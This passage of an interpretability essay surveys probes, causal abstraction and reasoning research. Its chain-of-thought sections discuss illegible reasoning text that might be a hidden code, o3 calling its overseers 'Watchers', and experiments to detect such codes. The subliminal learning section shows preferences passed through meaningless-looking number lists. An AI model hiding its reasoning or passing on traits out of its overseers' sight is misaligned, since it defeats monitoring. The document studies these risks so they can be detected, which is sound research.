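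This changes the probe's output by exactly *ζ′* − *ζ*. The researchers then compare the robot's actions with those it would take if the feature really had the new value.

One study examined task progress, measured as the fraction of time remaining. A linear probe at the first layer of the model's language component accounted for 95% of the variation in this measure. But when the instruction changed from moving a pear to moving an apple while the images stayed the same, the probe's prediction hardly changed. The prediction apparently depended on the images and not on the task.

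Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe at a later layer, using examples in which the instruction did not match what the robot was doing, and labelled all of these as having made no progress. The new probe did respond to the instruction, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation on ordinary examples. They count this as strong decodability, but it is less convincing than the definition suggests, because the probe may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the images.

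Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the first layer's activations to indicate that the task was 20% further along, but probes at later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The researchers conclude that progress can be decoded but not steered.

The failed edit does not rule out that π0.5 uses information about progress. The steering used the first-layer probe, which did not use the instruction, and the model might use a different signal at a later layer. The target was also demanding. Making the model represent the task as nearly finished does not move the robot's arm, so the robot could hardly make the movements that would be right several seconds later. A failed edit, like a failed decoder, is weaker evidence than a successful one.

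A person or a monitoring program outside the robot can use the signal even if the robot does not. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the first probe as an alarm for situations unlike those in training, because its estimate of progress stalls when the robot gets into difficulty.

### From use to belief

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can test the first criterion with a probe, and the other two by removing or changing the information and observing what the network does.

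The Othello network meets all three criteria. After an edit, it treats a black disc as white, which is a mistake about the game it is playing. In version (a) of the lever device, the stored bit and key together also meet them, since flipping the bit makes the device act as if the lever were in the other position. The bit in version (e) affects the door but carries no information about anything outside the device, so it cannot be wrong. The robot's progress signal meets the first criterion, but nobody has shown that it meets the second.

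Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that behaviour can mislead researchers about which representations a system uses. For example, people might judge an object's mass correctly even if their visual system represented only its texture, because they could notice that it looks like rock and reason from there. The visual system might also represent something that never reaches a decision, such as an object's apparent size before the system corrects for distance, and a test based on people's choices would miss it.

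Brooke-Wilson recommends looking for relations among states. A state that represents mass should help produce expectations about related things, such as how deeply an object will sink into a pillow. Decoding both the mass and the expected dent would give researchers better evidence than decoding the mass alone. This could help with a partly opaque representation, because researchers might use the states they can read to work out the role of one they cannot. It would not help if all the related states were equally opaque.

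In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for saying that a language model's internal state represents what the model believes. The state should be accurate, usually matching the truth on subjects the model knows about. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for medicine. Finally, the model should use the state in deciding what to do. A state can meet each standard to some degree.

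Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks how researchers could identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify these attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if researchers know the complete proposition, the system could believe it, want it to be true or only be supposing it. Chalmers allows for looser versions of these attitudes that do not require a mind, so even a thermostat could have something like a goal.

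Chalmers says that many theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. Probes test for information, and interventions test for use. His example of an intervention is an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located activity in a language model that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they edited the model at that point, it completed the sentence with "Rome", and it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

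By Stich's standard, which requires beliefs to combine freely with other beliefs, the edited state is at best a poor example of a belief. When given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions.

Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running list of everything important that a system believes, wants or otherwise has an attitude towards. He accepts that some of the contents of these attitudes may not be expressible in any human language, and suggests that researchers might need new notation for them. The notation would make them easier to record, but researchers would still have to find out what each symbol meant.

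### Swapping states between runs

Researchers can test whether a network as a whole works like some simpler algorithm, instead of testing states one at a time. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if the algorithm's variables can be matched with parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

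Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a place in the network that might hold *S*.
2. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and copy the activations at that place.
3. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations there with the copied ones.

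If the place holds *S*, the network should now have 4 + 5 = 9 as its first sum, add 3, and answer 12 instead of 6. The hypothesis passes if the answers are right for every pair of inputs, and if the place that supposedly holds *z* passes a similar test. Unlike a probe, this test fails when the information stored there has no effect on the output.

In the lever device, swapping can reveal that two parts work together. Suppose an experimenter copies the stored bit from a day when the lever was up into a day when it was down. In version (a), the door follows the first day's lever only half the time, because the device unscrambles the bit with the second day's key. If she copies both the bit and the key, the door follows the first day's lever every time. In (e), copying the bit makes the door do what it did on the first day, but the door still has no connection with the lever.

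Geiger and colleagues applied their method to networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm breaks the sentences into matching phrases, works out how each pair is related, and combines the results. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, was right 88.5% of the time after further training on the task. A simpler network was right 46.3% of the time. The swaps showed that BERT's internal structure partly matched the algorithm's, but the simpler network's did not.

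A match between predicted and actual effects can leave some questions about content open. Suppose a network carries *x*, *y* and *z* forward separately and adds all three at the end. Replacing *x* and *y* together would have the effect predicted by an algorithm that adds *x* and *y* first, and replacing *y* and *z* together would have the effect predicted by one that adds *y* and *z* first. Quine's question about how speakers divide the sentence ABC raises the same difficulty.

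### A mapping that fits everything

In the simplest version of causal abstraction, each variable corresponds to a particular set of units. Networks often spread information across many units, so researchers also look for variables in combinations of them. They use a *mapping* that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. To change a variable, they translate the activations, change the variable's value, and translate the result back into activations for the network to use.

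Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that this test becomes trivial if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, some set of activations makes the later layers produce it.

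The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose the mapping is a huge table that identifies each input from its activations. When the researchers set the first sum to 9 in the run on 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm would answer 12. The table lists that answer and supplies any activations that make the network answer 12 too, such as those from a run on 0, 3 and 9. The network passes, but it would pass even if it had never computed *x* + *y*, because the table already contains the algorithm's answers.

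Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice with language models whose parameters were still random. These models could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Yet with sufficiently flexible mappings, their responses to swaps matched those of an algorithm for the task 100% of the time.

### Which mappings to allow

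The result means that researchers have to justify the mappings they allow, though it does not undermine every use of causal abstraction. Most researchers use linear mappings, for much the same reason that they choose linear decoders. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and version (a) of the lever device uses information that no linear decoder could extract.

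A better-motivated rule would limit the mapping to operations the consumer can perform. The mechanism in (a) compares two bits, so a mapping that compares them adds nothing the mechanism doesn't already do. A table that solved the whole problem would do far more than the mechanism can. This rule fits the consumer-based account of representation and would allow different mappings for different systems. The rule is hard to apply to a large network because researchers rarely know what the later layers do with a state. Those layers may also together be able to do so much that the rule would exclude very little.

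Researchers can at least reject mappings that are clearly too flexible. They can try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, much as they use random networks to check probes, and on algorithms they know are wrong. If it fits these equally well, a match with the trained network means little. They can also fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others. This would rule out a mapping that is just a lookup table, because it would have no entries for the new inputs, but not one that had learned to perform the algorithm itself.

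Causal abstraction could provide evidence for a representation whose content is only partly known, because the algorithm's variables don't need everyday names. A researcher might propose that a network computes some quantity from the first half of its input, that the quantity has three possible values, and that the network uses it to choose its last step. Swaps could confirm all of this before anyone knew what the three values stood for. Requiring the quantity to depend on the input would exclude a coin toss like the one in version (e). The mapping must also be suitably limited, because otherwise even an untrained network might pass the test.

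## Reasoning in language models that people cannot read

A language model can keep intermediate results in text as well as in its activations. Before giving a final answer, it may work through the problem at length in text called a *chain of thought*. It produces this text one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers found in 2022 that asking a model to "think step by step" improved its answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how companies have since trained models to do this automatically.

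Most chains of thought read like long-winded English, but some contain passages that nobody can follow. In one test, a researcher asked R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many organic products a chemical reaction could have. R1 began with sensible chemistry, later wrote "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one, different fates", and ended with a plain answer of 2.

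In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) considers three explanations for illegible passages. They may be a *by-product* of training that does nothing for the model. They may be *filler*, which helps the model reach an answer even though the words mean nothing. Or they may be a *code*, in which the words have a meaning that people cannot read, and only then would the text be an opaque representation.

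### Cutting the text where it becomes illegible

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, after removing the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models (R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 and six versions of Claude), trained with reinforcement learning to produce correct answers after a long chain of thought. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's output. GPT-4o graded the chains for legibility, giving higher scores to less legible text.

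Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages, then returned to normal language in its final answer. Reinforcement learning seemed to be responsible, since DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, almost never wrote them. The passages tended to come late in a chain of thought, and they were more common on harder questions even after Jose controlled for chain length.

To test whether QwQ was using the illegible passages, Jose cut its reasoning chains where the illegibility score reached 6, gave it only the part before the cut, and required an immediate answer. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy fell by 53%, while Jose elsewhere describes a 36% increase in incorrect answers. If both figures are relative changes, and every answer counts as right or wrong, they fit a fall in right answers from about 40% to 19% and a rise in wrong answers from about 60% to 81%.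 They are unlikely to be percentage points, because a fall of 53 points would require QwQ to have answered more than half the questions correctly with its full reasoning chains, and R1 managed only about 40% on the same kind of test.

The cut also removes any legible text that came later. Suppose a model adding 38, 45 and 21 writes "38 plus 45 is 83", then some nonsense words, then "83 plus 21 is 104". A cut at the first nonsense word removes the second sum, so the model may well get the answer wrong even if the nonsense did nothing. Jose repeated the test with much shorter passages and got similar results, but a cut still removes everything after it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models only the beginnings of their chains on mathematics problems. The models' accuracy depended on how often the beginning already stated the answer. QwQ's accuracy may likewise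 have dropped only because it had not yet finished reasoning.

Jose also collected 100 chains from QwQ for each question and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. The average correlation across questions was close to zero (r = 0.061), although legibility correlated with success on some questions and with failure on others. He takes this as evidence against a code, because a code worth inventing should work better than English. The correlation would be near zero if the illegible text were a harmless by-product, but it could also be near zero if the model had drifted into a code that works about as well as English.

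### A badly configured server

Some of the illegible text may have come from faulty computers. Jose had used R1 through a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, and his went to Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist re-ran the test in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), using the same code but a different host, Novita. Each run covered 100 questions, with three chains per question.

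| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (re-run) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of the chains from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's chains were least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time through Targon and 48% through Novita. Nostalgebraist concluded that Targon had probably set the model up badly, and that a bad setup makes R1 produce what the post calls "token soup".

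Jose found this convincing and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. He thinks the results for QwQ depend less on the host, but he isn't confident, and the re-run did not repeat the test that cut QwQ's chains. The passage about "Mom" came from R1, so a faulty server may well have caused it, and a reader could not have known this from the text alone.

The re-run doesn't explain all strange reasoning. Nostalgebraist still finds the chains of OpenAI's o3 much odder than those of a properly configured R1. Readers have worked out the meaning of at least one of o3's peculiar terms by comparing many chains. "Watchers" refers to the people overseeing the model.

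### How text can help without content

Text that has nothing to do with a problem can still help a model solve it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on problems, solutions and *traces*, which are records of the steps a conventional program took to reach each solution. The program was A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route, according to an earlier abstract of the paper. Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained without traces, but they sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct solution.

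Other models learned from corrupted traces, whose steps were unrelated to the problem. They performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on problems unlike those in training. A model that imitated corrupted traces perfectly would write text containing no information about its problem, so something other than the content of the traces must have helped these models.

This result shows that filler is possible, but R1 and QwQ developed their chains differently, through reinforcement learning, which rewards any text that leads to correct answers. That could include text with useful content. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their own models, accuracy improved but the traces became no more valid. The traces could still be a code, since a trace could be invalid by the program's rules and still contain something the model uses.

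Filler could help because a transformer computes a new set of activations at every token. A hundred dots after a question contain no information about it, but they let the model compute a hundred more sets of activations. These can include information from the question, and the model can use them when it answers. Text might also act as a cue. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on *Beyond Semantics*, told Quanta Magazine that the words may work like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory.

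In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models by adding the same filler tokens after every question, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals, and requiring an immediate answer. The number sequence raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers.

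The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 13 percentage points. It also reports a gain of 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but the researchers could not insert filler into that model's output themselves and warn that this may have biased which answers they counted. Some models did not improve. Counting helped Opus 4.5 more than any other filler did, but it didn't improve Qwen3-235B's arithmetic or multiplication.

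They then tested Qwen3-235B on counting the variables in short computer programs. Animal names helped a lot, Fibonacci numbers only a little. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but copied in activations from a run with animal names. Copying activations from layers 0 to 30, out of 94, recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying from layer 70 or later lowered its accuracy, and copying at a single position was not enough.

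Linear probes could also predict the correct answer from activations averaged over the filler. From layer 15 onwards, they did better with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler. Whether or not the model used this information, activations over the filler can contain information about the problem that the words do not, so deciphering the animal names would not reveal it.

Filler must sometimes help even when no computation on the problem takes place at the filler positions. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without first seeing worked examples, the gain from filler remained after researchers blocked those positions from receiving any information from the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

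### Reasoning text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a chain of thought as the stored state of a computation, not as an explanation of it. The paper compares a language model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. This person has to write down anything they will need later, but the board won't show every calculation, and the words may mean something only to the writer.

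In symbols, if *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means adding a token to the end. A model can reuse activations from earlier steps to save time, but it could recompute them from the text, so they carry nothing extra forward.

Their example of a code uses a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from all the earlier ones. A second version adds 10 to each number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when using it again. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well, but a reader who took these numbers for the Catalan numbers would be wrong.

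On a consumer-based account of representation, "15" here represents 5, because 5 is the value the program needs. An investigator could discover this by changing the text. The program normally calculates the fifth number as 1 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 14 and writes 24. If someone changes 15 to 16, the program will use 6 instead of 5, get 16 and write 26. If it used the written numbers at face value, the same change would increase the next number by 22 instead of 2.

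Levy and colleagues show that a chain of thought could be a code, but they don't show that any model has invented one. Their framework fits filler less well than it fits a code or ordinary reasoning, because an unchanging list of animals stores nothing about the current problem. They allow for a small exception, because each additional token, whatever it is, slightly increases how much a model can compute.

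### Searching vectors for the expected steps

In *latent reasoning*, a model does some of its work without writing words. It feeds the activation from its last layer back in as the next input, so a sequence of vectors replaces the chain of thought. Two well-known designs, Coconut and CODI, learn to do this from models that reason in text. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) points out that researchers describe these vectors as containing the written steps they replaced, but usually report only accuracy and how many tokens the model saved.

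Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for the reasoning steps themselves in small Coconut and CODI models that used six latent vectors per question. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answer without any latent vectors. On school arithmetic, they typically needed between half and two-thirds of the vectors to reach their final answer.

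In one of the arithmetic problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps for finding her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into the ten tokens the model would have been most likely to write at that point. Starting from the correct answer, 70, they searched the earlier lists for 30 and 40, then for the numbers that produce those. The table gives the share of problems for which they found a complete set of expected steps.

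| Type of search | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, also using numbers from the question | 93% | 71% |
| Correct answers, using only the vectors | 65% | 8% |
| Wrong answers, also using numbers from the question | 36% | 24% |
| Correct answers, best of five sets of steps from other problems | 7% | 2% |

Searching for expected steps could bias these results. The search starts from the correct answer. When the model answered wrongly, the correct answer was among the top ten tokens at the answer position only about half the time, which may partly explain the lower figures for wrong answers. Most problems also had several acceptable sets of steps, which gave the search more chances to succeed.

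The search can also accept a route that makes no sense. In the published lists for Carmen's problem, Coconut's vectors yield 80 as well as 30 and 40, so the search would accept 10 × 8 = 80 followed by 80 − 10 = 70, which multiplies the minutes for a crossword by the number of sudokus. Steps from other problems are a weak control because they usually lead to a different answer and can fail for that reason alone. A better control would search for wrong steps that lead from the same numbers to the same answer.

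The method can miss real steps too. In one problem, the model seems to have added three numbers at once where the expected solution added two and then the third. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on how interpretable the vectors are. For Coconut, the rate fell from 99% on two-step solutions to 38% on five-step ones. These findings are good evidence that the vectors often contain the intermediate results, but weaker evidence that the model combined them in the expected way. Searching for known steps also can't show what an unfamiliar method would look like.

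*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) goes further and calls latent vectors faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process. Part of its evidence is that averaged vectors predicted the top token of the matching written step with 38% accuracy, well above chance, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Changing the vectors

In 2026, several groups tested latent reasoning by changing the vectors and observing the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on short calculations. Each calculation multiplies the first number in a list by the second and adds 1, then does the same with the result and each later number. Any result of 50 or more is replaced by its remainder after division by 50. For the list 3, 4, 7, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 7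 + 1 = 92, so the answer is the remainder, 42.

They could decode the intermediate result from all six latent positions. They then gave the model a wrong second number and copied in activations from a correct run. Copying at the marker that opens the latent steps restored all the correct answers. Copying at the first latent position restored about 80%, at the second about 70%, and at later positions none. Copying in activations at the same early positions from a list with the same last number but a different intermediate result also changed the model's answer. The early vectors therefore pass the usual tests for whether a model uses a representation.

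The later vectors are harder to assess. In another test, Liang and Pan let the model use only one latent position at a time to produce its answer, and any of the first four recovered most of the accuracy. The model apparently kept several copies of the intermediate result, so correcting one late copy may have failed because the others still held the wrong value.

When lists required four or more rounds of calculation, the researchers could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results. When they divided by a prime number instead of 50, accuracy fell and signs of step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared. They attribute this to how much information the model has to store. Multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 leaves a remainder of 30 after dividing by 50, so the model no longer needs to store which of the three it had. With a prime divisor, different numbers always give different remainders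 unless the multiplication produces zero, so the model can discard less.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one latent vector at a time with zeros in larger Coconut and CODI models. On school mathematics, several models changed their answers in 10% to 20% of cases or more. On common-sense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Such low figures could mean that a model barely used its latent vectors or that it kept copies of their contents elsewhere.

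Replacing all the vectors at once avoids the problem of copies. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) kept each question the same but swapped in vectors that the model had produced for a version of the question designed to mislead it. The accuracy of one model, CoLaR, fell from 27.33% to 1.00%, while the accuracy of another, RoT, fell only from 24.33% to 23.67%. Models can therefore differ greatly in how much their answers depend on latent reasoning.

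In models that reason about images, the vectors often behave like filler. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four designs and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy when its vectors were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative content, such as random noise. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) replaced the vectors in a model called UniVLR with noise, vectors for a blank image, or vectors from an example with a different answer. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. In *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026), replacing the vectors changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points, but altering the markers around them had a strong effect.

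These models still had access to the original image when they answered, so the experiments show only that the models didn't need what was in the vectors. The vectors might still have contained information about the image.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell a code from filler, researchers need a task on which filler cannot help much, such as those He and colleagues describe. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can perform only a limited number of calculations in sequence, however long its input. Filler lets it do more calculations in parallel, while writing down a result and using it in the next pass lets it do more in sequence.

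A task's *ceiling* is the best accuracy possible with a limited number of sequential steps. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content, the model's accuracy provably cannot stay above the ceiling. This holds however the model was trained and whether or not people can read the chain.

One task the researchers used is like working out the combined effect of a long list of instructions for rearranging five cards. Each instruction comes from a set of 60 rearrangements, and the combined effect is also one of the 60. Small transformers that wrote down the result after each instruction could solve lists of every length tested. When the researchers erased this text, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60.

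Suppose reinforcement learning had produced a model that solved the card task with partly illegible chains of thought. An experimenter could give it 20 instructions, let it write, and then give it 20 more. She could repeat this with a second problem in which the first 20 instructions have a different combined effect and the last 20 are the same. Before asking for an answer, she could remove the illegible passages the model wrote after the first 20 instructions, or swap them between the two problems.

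| Explanation | After removing the passages | After swapping the passages |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Still correct | Still correct |
| Filler | More errors | Still correct |
| Code | More errors | The answer to the other problem |

She would need to stop the model from restarting from the first instruction, for example by limiting how much more it could write. Removing passages might also confuse a model that had always had them. To avoid mistaking that confusion for a loss of useful text, she could first train a copy of the model on chains without the passages. She could also repeat the experiment with longer lists. Filler can help only while a list is short enough for the model to handle in a few passes, so a benefit that continued on much longer lists would be evidence that the passages are a code rather than filler.

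The swap gives the clearest evidence because it should produce a particular wrong answer. If swapping only disrupted the model, it would give the other problem's answer only about once in 60 attempts. She could also swap passages between two different lists whose first halves have the same combined effect, which should leave the answer unchanged. If these predictions held, she would know that the model used the passages to track how the first 20 instructions had rearranged the cards, even if she never learned to read them.

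## Whether another system can read what people cannot

In the card task, a second model might be able to use passages that the experimenter cannot read. Suppose she gave it those passages and only the last 20 of the 40 instructions, and it worked out the combined effect of all 40. The second model never saw the first 20 instructions, so the passages must contain information about them. She could then conclude that the passages are not noise, even though she still could not read them.

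She would know less about the model that wrote the passages. In version (b) of the lever device, nothing uses the stored bit, but another machine with the key could recover the lever's position. Another reader's success shows that a state holds information that reader can use, but not that the original system used it or what the state stood for.

### Joining two networks

*Stitching*, introduced by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in 2015, tests whether one network can read another's activations directly. Researchers join the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small connecting layer, and train only that layer. If the joined network is nearly as accurate as B was, B's later layers can use A's activations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined image networks of the same design without losing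 accuracy, even when one had learned from labelled pictures and the other from unlabelled ones.

Two networks can be joined successfully even if they represent unrelated things. Suppose A sorts birdsong into ten species and B sorts handwritten digits. If A's activations form ten well-separated clusters, the connecting layer could learn to map each species to a different digit, and B's later layers would then sort the recordings correctly. The join would work because both networks separate their inputs into ten groups, even though B has learned nothing about birds.

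Translating between embeddings is a harder test. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes to summarise a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. Two models usually give the same text very different lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced the first method for translating one model's embeddings into another's without any matching pairs. Their program receives a pile of embeddings from each model, and the two piles come from different texts. It learns to convert both kinds into a shared form and back, subject to three demands:

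- A translated embedding must be hard to tell from a real one.
- Translating an embedding there and back must return the original.
- Texts that were close together must stay close together.

For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own embeddings of those texts. A similarity of 1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embeddings using only linear transformations.

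The models must therefore arrange texts in similar ways. But matching their arrangements doesn't by itself reveal what they represent, just as laying one unlabelled map over another can show that both probably depict the same place, but not which place. Shape alone may not even determine the correct match, since one square fits over another in eight ways.

Jha and colleagues warn that a thief who stole only a database of embeddings could extract sensitive information about the documents, because he could translate the embeddings into the space of a model he runs himself and check where that model places any text he chooses. If he could not interpret either space, he would learn nothing about the documents from the translation.

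### Numbers that pass on a preference

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a signal that affects some models but looks meaningless to people. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

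Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's parameters fixed and learns a limited correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was moderately complex, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student was trained on numbers preceded by the standard instruction "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." When asked questions such as what its favourite animal was, with the same instruction in place, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in 13%.

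Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA. LoRA may not explain the results with OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The student does not seem to read the numbers in the ordinary sense. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the preference. A student that starts out like the teacher can apparently learn to imitate its numbers by becoming more like it in other ways too, and so picks up its preference for owls. The numbers carry information about the teacher, and whether they have any effect depends on which model receives them. But they are closer to a causal mediator than to a message, because the student never uses them to find out about owls.

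### Teaching chess without naming the concept

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that people lacked:

1. They collected positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for directions in its activations that separated the preferred lines from the rejected ones, and treated each direction as a possible concept.
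2. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet choose the right moves, on example positions for each concept. They kept the concept only if this student then did better on new positions of the same kind.
3. They compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and discarded concepts that the human games could account for just as well.
4. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried a new set.

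All four grandmasters did better on the last set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. No comparison group studied ordinary positions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters also solved too few positions for the smaller gains to mean much.

The second step is the most useful for opaque representations because it let the researchers show that a group of positions had something learnable in common before anyone had described it. However, it also discarded every concept that the student failed to learn, and these may have included the hardest ones for people to understand. A grandmaster who finds the right moves may also have learned a different rule that happens to recommend the same moves.

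### Putting activations into words

Other researchers train language models to describe activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholders. At each placeholder, the researchers take the oracle's own activation *h* and add the activation they are asking about, *v*, rescaled to the same length:

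*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions that the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to supply the words just before or after the activation.

Nobody has known answers for an opaque state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them by training two models together. The *verbaliser* writes a description of an activation *h*, and the *reconstructor* uses only that description to produce an estimate, *ĥ*. Training rewards accurate estimates. If *h̄* is the average activation and E means the average over many examples, the share of variation that the descriptions preserve is

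1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

The fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it is always exactly right. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Anything in an activation that words cannot express would be in the unexplained 20% to 40%, along with noise and whatever the two models had failed to learn.

The reward doesn't require the description to make sense to people. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, so one model could use text from another that people could not follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. They then checked the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse,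 which suggests that the reconstructor relied mainly on the ordinary meaning.

The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes are more reliable, as are statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

An intervention gave better evidence that some descriptions reflect what a model is using. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and changed related words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference between them to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude changed its rhyme as they intended.

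Researchers disagree about how training affects accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Their alternative method models the range of activations that would fit a description instead of making one best guess. It kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

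In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the age group of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's writer, or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 wordings of each question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. Bazzani and Mossing take this as evidence that the activations contain information that Qwen does not report when asked directly.

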